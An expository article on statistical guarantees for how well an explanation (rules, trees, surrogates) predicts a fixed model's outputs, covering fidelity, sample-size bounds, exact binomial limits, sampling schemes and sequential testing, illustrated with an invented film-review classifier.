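# Statistical guarantees on how well an explanation predicts a fixed model

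## Background: an explanation treated as a prediction about a fixed model

An explanation of a trained machine-learning model is a statement, simpler than the model, about what the model outputs on some set of inputs. It can be a list of if-then rules, a small decision tree, a linear formula or an English sentence. People write explanations because a neural network is a very long list of numbers that nobody can read directly. An explanation that is easy to read can still be wrong, and one way to check it is to treat it as a prediction. To do this, one records what the explanation predicts for each new input, runs the model on the same inputs, and counts how often the two agree.

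Counting an explanation's errors on test inputs can give a statistical guarantee under four conditions. The model, f, has parameters that do not change during the test. The explanation, g, gives a definite predicted output g(x) for every input x that it applies to. The test inputs come from a specified probability distribution, D. The inputs are also fresh, meaning that the tester draws them from D independently of everything that went into building or choosing g. We can then use elementary statistics to show from the count that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the explanation is wrong about f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D. This is usually called a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee.

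Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) defined learning as a task in which the learner receives random examples from an arbitrary distribution and must, with high probability, output a program that errs on only a small share of that distribution. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) fitted decision trees to neural networks, using each network only as a black box that answers queries. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) combined the two by extracting trees from BERT-based language models with a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, the kind Valiant had defined.

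### An invented example

Suppose a company has trained a classifier f that takes a film review and outputs "positive" or "negative", and has frozen it. An analyst proposes this explanation g:

1. If the review contains "boring", f outputs negative.
2. Otherwise, if it contains "great", f outputs positive.
3. Otherwise, f outputs negative.

The rules are crude, but they can be shown to be wrong, unlike the statement "the classifier is sensitive to emotional tone", which does not predict the output for any particular review. The classifier, the rules and the ten reviews below are made up. The last column gives the reviewer's own opinion of the film, which the test does not use.

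| | Review | Rule | g predicts | f outputs | Agree? | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boring from the first scene. | 1 | negative | negative | yes | negative |
| 2 | Great photography, boring story. | 1 | negative | negative | yes | negative |
| 3 | I expected a boring film and was wrong. | 1 | negative | negative | yes | positive |
| 4 | Never boring, not for a minute. | 1 | negative | positive | no | positive |
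| 5 | A great cast and a great script. | 2 | positive | positive | yes | positive |
| 6 | Great fun for the children. | 2 | positive | positive | yes | positive |
| 7 | A great disappointment. | 2 | positive | negative | no | negative |
| 8 | Two hours I will not get back. | 3 | negative | negative | yes | negative |
| 9 | The ending made me cry. | 3 | negative | negative | yes | positive |
| 10 | My whole family loved it. | 3 | negative | positive | no | positive |

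### Fidelity, precision and coverage

Fidelity is the probability, over inputs from D, that the explanation's prediction matches the model's output:

fidelity(g) = Pr[ g(x) = f(x) ], with x drawn from D.

The disagreement rate is one minus this. To get exact values from the table, let D pick each of the ten reviews with probability 1/10. Then g has fidelity 7/10 and disagreement rate 3/10. In a real audit D covers far more reviews than anyone will ever run, and the share of agreements in a sample only estimates the fidelity. (The vocabulary varies here. Ozaki and colleagues use "fidelity" for the share of agreements on a given set of examples and "probabilistic fidelity" for the probability under D. The probability is what a guarantee is about, so it gets the plain name here.)

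The three rules together form a global surrogate, a simpler model g that predicts f on every input. Surrogates are appealing because a user can reason with g instead of querying f, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). The survey distinguishes agreement on a finite set of points from the much stronger requirement that g(x) = f(x) for every x in the domain, which sampling cannot establish.

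A local rule claims less. Take rule 1 alone: "if the review contains 'boring', f outputs negative". It predicts nothing about the other reviews, so it needs two numbers. Write A(x) = 1 when the rule applies to x, and y for the output that the rule predicts:

coverage(A) = Pr[ A(x) = 1 ]

precision(A) = Pr[ f(x) = y, given A(x) = 1 ]

with x drawn from D in both. Rule 1 applies to reviews 1 to 4, so its coverage is 0.4, and f outputs negative on three of those four, so its precision is 0.75. Both definitions follow Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, who use them for if-then rules that an algorithm finds by search around a single input. Neither number means much alone. A rule that quotes review 5 word for word has precision 1 and coverage 0.1, and it teaches the reader about one review.

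The fidelity of a rule list is the sum of coverage times precision over its rules, where each rule applies only to the inputs that reach it. Here that is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.7. On its own, the rule "contains 'great', so positive" also applies to review 2, which rule 1 catches in the list, and its precision drops from 2/3 to 1/2. Someone who remembers one rule from a well-tested list and uses it alone is therefore using a different explanation, and the list's fidelity does not carry over to it.

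An overall average can also mislead when the explanation is a linear formula. The common method LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of one input. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that such a formula may match the classifier well on average over the input's neighbourhood and still be wrong on the inputs that share the features it highlights, which is where a user would apply it. Precision on those inputs is then more useful than the overall average.

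All of this assumes that one can tell whether a rule applies, which is not possible for many popular explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues show a LIME explanation in which the word "not" counts towards positive sentiment, because the sentence contained "not bad". The explanation doesn't indicate where this stops being true, so a reader might wrongly apply it to "not good". Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, call explanations "intelligible" when one can assess, for any input, whether the explanation applies to it. Decision trees and if-then rules meet this definition, but a list of feature weights does not if it comes without a stated region, and its precision is undefined until its author supplies one.

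### When the output is a number

Many models output a score instead of a class. If f gives a review a 0.83 probability of being positive and g predicts 0.78, exact equality is the wrong test. There are two standard alternatives.

A tolerance turns the score back into a yes-or-no question, such as whether |g(x) − f(x)| ≤ 0.1. Everything about fidelity then applies unchanged, but a miss of 0.11 counts the same as a miss of 0.9. The alternative is a bounded loss, a penalty between 0 and 1 such as |g(x) − f(x)| itself, whose expected value under D replaces the disagreement rate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) frames explanation in general this way, as a surrogate whose quality is its expected discrepancy over a distribution of queries. A bounded loss accounts for the size of each miss, but its average doesn't distinguish many small misses from a few large ones. An average loss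 of 0.05 can mean that g is off by 0.05 everywhere, or that it is completely wrong on one input in twenty and exact on the rest. A tolerance is therefore often easier to act on if the user knows how large an error matters.

Explanation papers often report R² instead, as *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) does. R² is the share of the variance in the model's predictions that the surrogate accounts for. It is a ratio of two averages, has no lower limit, and changes with how much f varies on the chosen inputs. The argument below covers averages of bounded quantities, so it does not apply directly to R².

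### Fidelity is not accuracy

The test needs no human labels, because running f on a review shows whether g was right about it. Labelled data is usually the expensive part of an evaluation, but here each additional test case requires only one more query to the model.

The drawback is that the result applies only to f. In the table, f matches the reviewer's verdict on eight of the ten reviews, g matches the verdict on five, and g matches f on seven. Reviews 3 and 9 count in favour of g because it made the same mistakes as f, and an explanation of a flawed classifier should reproduce its flaws.

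Craven and Shavlik reported the accuracy of trees extracted from neural networks alongside the trees' agreement with those networks. On a heart-disease data set, the network was right on 84.5% of test cases and the tree on 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1%. On a data set of DNA promoters, the tree was right on 87.6% of cases but agreed with the network on only 85.7%. The second tree thus predicted the true labels slightly better than it predicted the outputs of the network it was meant to describe, so its accuracy would have been the wrong measure of how well it explained the network.

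### Why the test reduces to coin flips

The guarantee does not depend on the size of the model, so it also holds for a network with billions of parameters.

Once the model f and the explanation g are fixed, whether g(x) equals f(x) is settled for every possible input x. We don't need to know in advance where they agree, only that this doesn't change. The disagreement rate p is the probability that f and g disagree on an input drawn from D, and it is a single unknown number.

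Now draw fresh inputs x₁, …, xₙ independently from D, and let Zᵢ be 1 if g and f disagree on xᵢ and 0 if they agree. Each Zᵢ depends on xᵢ alone, so the Zᵢ are independent because the inputs are. Each equals 1 with the same probability p. That is the description of n flips of one biased coin, and the number of disagreements K = Z₁ + … + Zₙ follows the binomial distribution:

Pr[ K = k ] = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

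where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Hsu (2023), in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*, gives the consequences for the error rate of any fixed classifier: the observed rate K/n equals p on average, and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). If g really disagrees with f on 30% of reviews, a sample of 100 will show about 30 disagreements, give or take 4.6.

None of this refers to the model's parameter count, architecture or training method. These affect how hard it is to find a good g and how much compute each query takes, but once g is chosen they can affect the test only through p. Langford's (2005) *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* proves the corresponding bound for every distribution and every classifier. The bound concerns how accurately a classifier predicts a label, and the proof makes no assumption about where the label comes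 from. It therefore applies to explanations, with g as the classifier and f(x) as the label. The bound also allows labels that are partly random, so it covers a model that samples its outputs, provided that each query uses new, independent randomness.

The assumptions behind the guarantee are easy to break in practice. If the analyst looks at the sample and then edits rule 2, g depends on the sampled inputs, and the flips no longer come from one coin fixed beforehand. If the tester picks five films and takes twenty reviews of each, reviews of the same film share plot details and vocabulary, so they are not independent. The guarantee depends on independent draws from D, which Langford calls the only unverifiable assumption in his model.

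Current work applies the same reasoning to explanations much richer than three rules. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) extracts a register automaton, a small state machine with some memory, from a black-box model. The procedure draws independent inputs, counts how often the automaton and the model disagree, and accepts the automaton only if the count stays below a threshold. A concentration bound, which limits how far a sample average is likely to fall from the true average, then gives a lower bound on fidelity. The report states that acceptance means fidelity under D, not exact equivalence.

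### What the confidence level refers to

Suppose an auditor tests a better explanation and reports, with 95% confidence, that g disagrees with f on at most 8% of reviews. The 8% is a share of reviews, while the 95% is how often random samples like the auditor's would give a correct bound.

Suppose a thousand auditors test the same g against the same f, each with a fresh sample. Some will happen to draw reviews on which g does unusually well and will publish too optimistic a bound. A 95% confidence level means that the method produces a true bound with probability at least 0.95, so on average no more than 50 of the thousand would publish a false one. The disagreement rate is the same for all the auditors; only the samples and the reported bounds vary. In Langford's illustration, a weather predictor errs on 38 of 100 test days, and the exact binomial calculation at 90% confidence puts its true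 error rate between 0.30 and 0.47. The 90% describes how often intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate over repeated draws of 100 days.

The chance that g is right about the next review is therefore its fidelity, which is at least 92% if the auditor's bound is true, and not the 95% confidence. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% reduces the risk of being misled by an unlucky sample but doesn't change how faithful g is. Fidelity and confidence are easy to confuse partly because they often have similar values. Valiant used a single parameter for both in his original definition, though he remarked that two would be more precise.

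### When someone has to interpret the explanation

A computer can execute the three rules about "boring" and "great", and any two people who apply them will get the same predictions. Many other explanations require a reader's judgment. To get a prediction from "The classifier penalizes complaints about pacing", a reader must decide whether a given review complains about pacing and whether the complaint outweighs the praise. The predictions, and therefore the measured fidelity, depend on both the explanation and the reader.

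This kind of test measures what researchers call simulatability, which is how well someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues make it central to their notion of understanding. They define "human precision" as the fraction of correct predictions among the cases where a person feels confident about what the model will do. Because studies with people are slow and expensive, many evaluations now have a language model make the predictions instead.

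The problem is that a capable reader can predict some outputs, and sometimes many, without the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models of up to 15 billion parameters to predict the outputs of text classifiers. They balanced the test cases so that the classifier was right on half of them, so a simulator that solved the task correctly would score 0.5. On several data sets, simulators given only the task description and the class names, with no explanation, scored above 0.7. On IMDB film reviews, the simulators' answers matched the correct label almost 100% of the time whatever explanation they had received, so they were judging the reviews and ignoring the classifier's mistakes. Explanations gave small gains with three of the four simulators, but the pattern reversed with Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing the class names with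 neutral labels such as "Class_0" did not fix the test, because the best-scoring "explanation" was then one that only revealed which label stood for which class.

An explanation's score can also depend on its wording, even when the reader is fixed. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of features, which are patterns of activity inside a language model that respond to particular kinds of text. One language model wrote each explanation and another scored it. In a common scoring method called fuzzing, the scorer judges whether marked words fit the explanation. Paraphrasing the explanations made fuzzing scores unreliable, with stable differences between features accounting for only about a quarter of the variance. Scores from two other methods remained reliable under paraphrase, so the weakness is specific to particular combinations of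 reader and task.

The coin-flip argument still holds. If the reader is a language model, the tester can hold it fixed along with its prompt and settings, and the bound then applies to the explanation and reader as a pair. A person is harder to hold fixed. Someone who learns after each answer whether it was correct will improve during the test, so the flips no longer share one probability. The bound also doesn't show how much of the score is due to the explanation. To measure that, the tester needs the same reader's score without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a predictor guess the model's answer to an altered question, first without the explanation and then with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a separate simulator without explanations as its baseline.

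Even the baseline needs care, because the test items can reveal the answer without the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing results for 500 features of the small language model GPT-2. A rule that did not use the explanation, and answered "yes" whenever the middle word of the passage was marked, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, but a rule that used only the number of marks, which depends less on that reconstruction, still reached 0.969. The explanations did help when the test used ordinary text cut at random positions and the scorer had to predict how strongly a feature responds to each word. One scorer's predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.331 with the right explanations and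 at 0.013 with shuffled ones.

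## How many fresh inputs are needed to bound fidelity

Suppose the analyst from the film-review example rewrites the three rules, freezes the new version g, and only then asks a tester to draw fresh reviews. The number of reviews the tester should draw depends on how close the estimate has to be and how much risk of an unlucky sample is acceptable. It also depends, more than one might expect, on how often g and f disagree.

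### Hoeffding's inequality

Let p be the true disagreement rate and p̂ = K/n the rate that the tester observes in n fresh inputs. In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality for the average of n independent quantities that all lie between 0 and 1. For disagreements it reads:

Pr[ |p̂ − p| > ε ] ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

The proof is short. Take any λ > 0. The observed rate exceeds p by at least ε exactly when exp(λ · Σ(Zᵢ − p)) is at least exp(λnε), where Zᵢ is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can reach a given threshold: the probability is at most its average divided by the threshold. The Zᵢ are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

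Pr[ p̂ − p ≥ ε ] ≤ exp(−λnε) · ( E[exp(λ(Z − p))] )ⁿ

A quantity between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4, so the expectation on the right is at most exp(λ²/8). The exponent is then −λnε + nλ²/8, which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals −2nε². The same argument covers observed rates that are too low, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2 in front.

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for n gives the sample complexity:

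n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.05, the bound requires 738 inputs. For ε = 0.01 at the same confidence, it requires 18,445, because the number of inputs is proportional to 1/ε² and making ε five times smaller takes 25 times as many. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% with ε = 0.05 has a much smaller effect, increasing the number only from 738 to 1,521.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends the same formula for planning experiments that test explanations of a network's internal workings. The experimenter changes activity inside the network and checks whether the explanation predicts the effect. The formula applies as long as each trial's score lies between 0 and 1.

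### The exact binomial limit

Suppose the tester draws 1,000 reviews and finds 20 disagreements. A tester is usually concerned only that the true rate is higher than the observed rate, so a one-sided limit is enough, and ln(1/δ) replaces ln(2/δ). At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 0.02 + √(ln 20 / 2000), or about 0.059.

That is a poor use of the data. The count K follows a binomial distribution exactly, so there is no need for an inequality that covers every possible bounded quantity. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit U is the disagreement rate at which a count as low as the observed one would have probability exactly δ:

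Σ C(n, k) · Uᵏ · (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = δ, summing over k from 0 to K

If an explanation's predictions disagree with the model's outputs on 20 of 1,000 fresh inputs, the exact binomial upper bound on the true disagreement rate is about 0.029 at 95% confidence. With Hoeffding's inequality, it would take roughly 18,500 inputs to get a bound this close to the observed rate of 0.02.

The limit U falls below the true disagreement rate p with probability at most δ. When it does, the probability under p of seeing K or fewer disagreements is less than δ. Only the lowest values of K satisfy this condition, and their total probability is at most δ. This holds for every n and p, without approximation.

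*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided interval, which puts half of the permitted error probability in each tail. For the 1,000 reviews, this interval runs from about 0.012 to 0.031. Its upper end is slightly higher than the one-sided bound of 0.029 because half of the error probability goes to a lower limit, which someone testing fidelity rarely needs.

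Many evaluations use the textbook formula p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which relies on the central limit theorem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show how it fails in small samples. If the sample contains no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean that perfect agreement was certain. In their simulations with 100 test questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

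Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one over Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too wide in practice. This advice is reasonable for error bars on a benchmark score but less so for a guarantee, because their simulations average over true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, while a guarantee has to hold at g's actual rate, which is often close to 0. With 299 inputs and no disagreements, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit is 0.90%. But if the true rate were just above 0.90%, a sample of 299 would contain no disagreements about 6.8% of the time, so the limit would be wrong more often than the promised 5%. The extra width of Clopper–Pearson keeps the error rate at or below 5% for every true rate.

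### Taking the variance into account

Hoeffding's proof replaced the variance of each Zᵢ by 1/4, the largest value it can have, which a coin reaches only at p = 1/2. If g and f disagree on 2% of reviews, the variance p(1 − p) is 0.0196, about a thirteenth of that. Bernstein-type bounds keep the variance σ² in the formula. One common form, true with probability at least 1 − δ, is:

p ≤ p̂ + √(2σ² · ln(1/δ) / n) + ln(1/δ) / (3n)

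When disagreement is rare, σ² is small, so the square-root term is small too. The last term shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. For a yes-or-no test, σ² = p(1 − p), and the largest p that satisfies the inequality for 20 disagreements in 1,000 is about 0.035. This closes most of the gap from 0.059 to 0.029.

For a yes-or-no test, software can compute the exact limit in one line of code, so there is no reason to settle for 0.035. Bernstein-type bounds become useful when the score is a bounded loss, such as |g(x) − f(x)|, because its average doesn't follow a binomial distribution. The tester then has to estimate the variance from the same sample, which makes the bound slightly looser. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, credit Maurer and Pontil (2009) and Audibert and colleagues (2009) with such "empirical Bernstein" bounds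 for fixed sample sizes.

Maurer and Pontil's bound can be much tighter than Hoeffding's when fidelity is measured by a loss. For an average loss of 0.05 over 1,000 inputs, Hoeffding's one-sided upper limit is 0.039 above the estimate. Maurer and Pontil's is about 0.009 above it if every input has the same loss, and about 0.027 above it if each loss is either 0 or 1.

### When the sample shows no disagreement

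A careful analyst may produce an explanation that passes the whole test without a single miss. The exact limit then has a simple form. If the true disagreement rate is η, one fresh input shows agreement with probability 1 − η, and n independent inputs all show agreement with probability (1 − η)ⁿ. A clean sample therefore certifies a rate of at most η, at confidence 1 − δ, as soon as

(1 − η)ⁿ ≤ δ

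For small η this is close to n = ln(1/δ)/η. At 95% confidence ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the limit after n clean inputs is about 3/n.

| Disagreement rate to rule out | Clean inputs at 95% | Clean inputs at 99% | Clean inputs at 95% using Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 1.5 million |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | about 1.5 trillion |

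The last column grows with 1/η², while the exact columns grow with 1/η. For a tester interested in rare disagreement, this difference determines whether the test is practical.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use the same calculation in interpretability research. A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly carries out some behaviour, and they tested which neurons a circuit-finding algorithm would keep when examples were deleted at random from its data. If the algorithm makes the same decision about a neuron in all 1,000 random deletions, they can certify that it makes that decision with probability at least 0.985. The 99.9% confidence level covers all 3,840 neurons at once, so each neuron is allowed only 1/3,840 of the 0.1% chance of error. They certify the circuit's stability, not its fidelity to the network, but the same arithmetic applies to fidelity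 too.

The numbers in the table are minimums, and a good explanation can easily fail such a strict test. Suppose g disagrees with f on 2% of reviews and the tester wants to certify "at most 5%". The claim is true, but a test of 59 reviews that permits no disagreements will pass g only 30% of the time. A test of 181 reviews that permits up to four disagreements gives the same guarantee and passes g about 70% of the time. A tester who expects some disagreement should use more inputs than the minimum, and should fix the number of inputs and permitted disagreements before testing.

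### Why better statistics cannot avoid the cost

Three million inputs is a lot for one claim, but no method that only draws inputs from D and looks at the outputs needs fewer.

Suppose g matches f perfectly, and a method always certifies "at most 1% disagreement" for a perfect explanation. Let f′ be a second model that gives the opposite output to f on a region with slightly more than 1% of the probability under D, and the same output everywhere else. A sample of n inputs misses that region with probability about 0.99ⁿ. When it does, the tester sees the same outputs f would have given, so the method wrongly certifies g as an explanation of f′. Keeping the probability of this error to at most 5% requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must again be at least 299. Allowing the method to reject a perfect explanation with some small probability β barely helps, since the probability of a false certificate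 is still at least 0.99ⁿ − β.

When the disagreement rate p is near 1/2, the observed rate over n inputs has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. Telling 49% from 51% therefore takes several thousand inputs, and the 1/ε² in Hoeffding's formula is unavoidable in this range.

The argument doesn't rule out using information that doesn't come from sampling. Nazeri and colleagues study the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Harmful answers are so rare that sampling usually gives a lower limit of zero. They instead read the model's own probabilities for each next word, search for harmful answers and add up the probabilities of those they find. The total is a lower limit that holds with certainty, so it needs no confidence level. But a fidelity guarantee needs an upper limit on the probability of failure, and finding a few failures doesn't help establish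 one.

### Rules that rarely apply

Only inputs that a rule covers help test its precision. Suppose a rule covers 1% of inputs drawn from D, and a tester wants to certify with 95% confidence that it is wrong on at most 1% of the inputs it covers. The tester needs 299 covered inputs, with no errors on any of them, and collecting these takes 299/0.01 = 29,900 draws on average. Because the number of draws varies, the tester needs nearly 33,000 to have a 95% chance of collecting enough covered inputs.

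Checking whether a review contains the word "boring" takes almost no compute, and the tester has to run the model only on the 299 reviews that do. Low coverage is therefore only a nuisance if model queries are the main constraint, but it becomes an obstacle when inputs are scarce. In a fixed collection of 10,000 reviews, a rule with 1% coverage applies to about 100, and 100 tests without a disagreement are only enough to certify a disagreement rate below 3%.

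### Stratified sampling

A tester who can sample directly from the inputs a rule covers doesn't need to discard any draws. If the rule covers reviews containing "boring", the tester can easily search the collection for that word and pick at random among the hits. Asking a language model to write new reviews containing "boring" would not be equivalent, because those reviews would come from a different distribution.

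Stratified sampling extends this to the whole input space. The tester divides it into groups, or strata, with known probabilities w₁, …, wₘ under D. The tester then draws nⱼ inputs from stratum j, observes a disagreement rate p̂ⱼ there, and combines the results:

p̂ = Σ wⱼ · p̂ⱼ, with variance Σ wⱼ² · pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / nⱼ

For a list of rules, the inputs that reach each rule form a natural stratum. The tester gets a separate precision limit for each rule and can combine these, weighted by the share of inputs reaching each rule, into a limit on the whole list's disagreement. If all the limits must hold together, each gets an equal share of δ. With three rules, this raises the requirement for a 1% limit from 299 clean inputs per rule to 408. The weights are easy to estimate accurately because finding which rule applies to an input takes no model queries.

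Stratifying lowers the variance of the overall estimate only if the strata differ in how often g fails. In the original ten-review example, the three rules were wrong on 1/4, 1/3 and 1/3 of their reviews, so stratifying by rule would have reduced the variance by less than 1%. If g instead fails on 30% of sarcastic reviews, which make up 5% of D, and on 0.1% of all others, the best split of the sample between the two groups cuts the variance by a factor of about 5.6. The best split gives each stratum a share proportional to wⱼ · √(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)), so the tester first needs a rough idea of the failure rates, perhaps from a separate pilot sample.

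Stratifying the sample never tightens the margin given by Hoeffding's inequality. For the weighted average, that margin depends on Σ wⱼ²/nⱼ, which is never smaller than its unstratified value of 1/n, however the tester divides the sample. Stratifying helps only with a bound that accounts for the variance, or with exact limits inside each stratum.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling also concentrates on suspicious inputs, but without fixed groups. The tester draws from another distribution q, which produces those inputs more often, and corrects for this by weighting each result:

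p̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · Zᵢ, where w(x) = D(x)/q(x)

An input that q produces five times as often as D does counts for one fifth. The estimate is right on average provided that q can produce every input that D can. Its variance is

( E[w(x) · Z] − p² ) / n

with the expectation taken under D. Ordinary sampling has w = 1 everywhere, which gives (p − p²)/n. So the method helps if the weights are below 1 where g fails and does harm if they are above 1 there.

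Suppose again that 5% of reviews are sarcastic, and the tester makes them half of the sample. Sarcastic reviews then have weight 0.1 and the others 1.9. If g disagrees with f on 2% of reviews and every disagreement is on a sarcastic one, the variance falls by a factor of about twelve. If every disagreement is on a review that isn't sarcastic, the variance nearly doubles. A worse mistake is to choose a q that almost never produces some ordinary kind of input, because the weights on those inputs become huge and a single disagreement there can dominate the estimate.

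Asiaee limits the size of the importance weights by sampling from a mixture. A fraction 1 − α of the draws comes from the original distribution and a fraction α from the suspicious one, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). The margin in a Hoeffding-type bound grows by the same factor. With α = 0.3 the factor is 1.43, so reaching a given margin takes about twice as many samples. The tester may change the suspicious distribution during the test in response to earlier failures, as long as they make each choice before seeing the next result.

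Adaptive sampling, which follows earlier failures, showed little measured benefit. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, using a variance-aware bound and five runs for each method. To show that a poor simplification had fidelity below 0.70, ordinary sampling took a median of 88 trials and adaptive sampling took 118. To certify that a good one had fidelity of at least 0.90, the medians were 1,217 and 3,800. The paper describes adaptive sampling as helpful for finding failures, and it did need fewer trials in three of the five matched runs of that task, but its median was higher. The guarantee is also weaker when no disagreements are found. If 299 draws from the mixture with α = 0.3 all show agreement, the upper bound on the disagreement rate under D is 1.43% rather than 1%, because any disagreements might lie outside the inputs the adaptive draws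 targeted.

### Stopping when the result looks good

All of the limits so far assume that the tester chose n before seeing any results. Suppose a tester wants to certify "at most 5%" and plans to run 59 reviews. After one disagreement, the tester extends the sample to 93, the size in the tables for one disagreement, and after a second, to 124, the size for two. Each of these is a valid 95% test if the tester chooses it in advance. But if the true rate is 5%, extending the sample this way raises the chance of a certificate from 4.8% at 59 reviews to 7.5% by 93 and 9.3% by 124. A tester who could keep extending the sample without limit would almost certainly get the certificate eventually.

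The problem is common because people watch evaluations while they run. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) considers evaluators who pay for each query and want to stop once the estimate is accurate enough, and points out that an ordinary interval may then lose its stated coverage. The remedy it adopts is a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … that are all correct together with high probability:

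Pr[ p lies in Cₙ for every n ≥ 1 ] ≥ 1 − δ

If all the intervals are simultaneously correct, the one at which the tester stops is also correct, whatever the reason for stopping.

The simplest construction applies Hoeffding's inequality at every n, each time with a smaller error probability δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). These probabilities add up to δ, so the chance that any of the intervals is wrong is at most δ. After 1,000 inputs the margin at 95% confidence is 0.095, compared with 0.043 for a sample size fixed in advance. A more careful construction by Howard and colleagues gives about 0.065, and they report that the best of their methods stay within twice the width of an ordinary interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) notes that bounds that shrink at the theoretically fastest rate tend to be wider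 at practical sample sizes and become tighter only at much larger ones.

Confidence sequences based on betting can also make good use of the variance. For each candidate value m of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next result will fall above or below m. If m is the true value, the game is fair, and the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The confidence sequence drops every m for which the money has reached 1/δ. In the digit-recognition experiments, Asiaee certified a fidelity of at least 0.90 for one simplified network after 64 trials with betting, compared with 1,141 with the Hoeffding-type sequence.

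As a check in one of those tests, Asiaee included a "simplified" network with nothing removed, so it could never disagree with the original. Certifying a fidelity of 0.90 took 64 trials with betting and 889 with the Hoeffding-type sequence. A tester who had fixed the sample size beforehand and used the clean-sample rule would have needed 29. For a fidelity of 0.95, the numbers are 125, 4,172 and 59. With betting, the freedom to look at every result and decide whether to stop roughly doubles the number of trials. That seems worthwhile, since someone running a fixed-size test will be tempted to extend it.

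A sample size that depends on the data can still be valid. Suppose a tester keeps drawing inputs until 299 of them satisfy a rule's condition. The decision to stop depends only on whether the rule applies, not on whether its predictions are correct, so the 299 results are still independent draws from the rule's region and the ordinary limit holds.

### Correlated inputs

Explanations of language models often predict something about every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Results from the same document are not independent, because if g mispredicts how f treats legal contracts, it will fail repeatedly in the same contract. So a tester who runs 100 documents of 200 tokens each has 20,000 results, but can't rely on the margin of about 0.01 that the formulas would give for 20,000 independent ones.

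If results from the same group have correlation ρ and each group has m results, then n results give about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, the 20,000 tokens give about as much information as 960 independent ones.

Evaluations of language models have the same problem when a benchmark includes several questions about one passage. A common correction adds a term to the variance of the average for every pair of results from the same passage. Bowyer and colleagues tested the resulting "clustered" standard error on simulated data and found that with few data points, its intervals still contained the true value less often than they should. The correction relies on the central limit theorem, which here requires a large number of passages.

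A guarantee that holds even when tokens within a document are correlated treats each document as one sample. The tester draws documents independently, computes the share of tokens in each on which g and f disagree, and applies a bound for the average of values between 0 and 1, with n equal to the number of documents. For 100 documents, Hoeffding's margin is 0.136, more than ten times the margin calculated from the token count. A variance-aware bound will usually be tighter if disagreement rates are similar across documents. This average counts every document equally, so it differs from the rate per token when long documents are harder to predict than short ones. If g and f agree on all 20,000 tokens, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 3% of documents would show any disagreement in such a test. Testing more tokens from the same 100 documents would not lower that 3% bound.

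### Unbounded losses

If f outputs a probability for every possible next word and g predicts those probabilities, a common measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(f's probability / g's probability) over words drawn from f. It has no upper limit and is infinite if g gives zero probability to a word that f might produce.

Without some further assumption, no sample size can guarantee a bound on the average of a loss that has no upper limit. Suppose the loss is 0 on 99.9% of inputs and 10,000 on the rest. The average loss is 10, but there is about a 74% chance that 299 fresh inputs will all have a loss of 0. Replacing 10,000 with a larger number can make the true average arbitrarily large without changing that probability.

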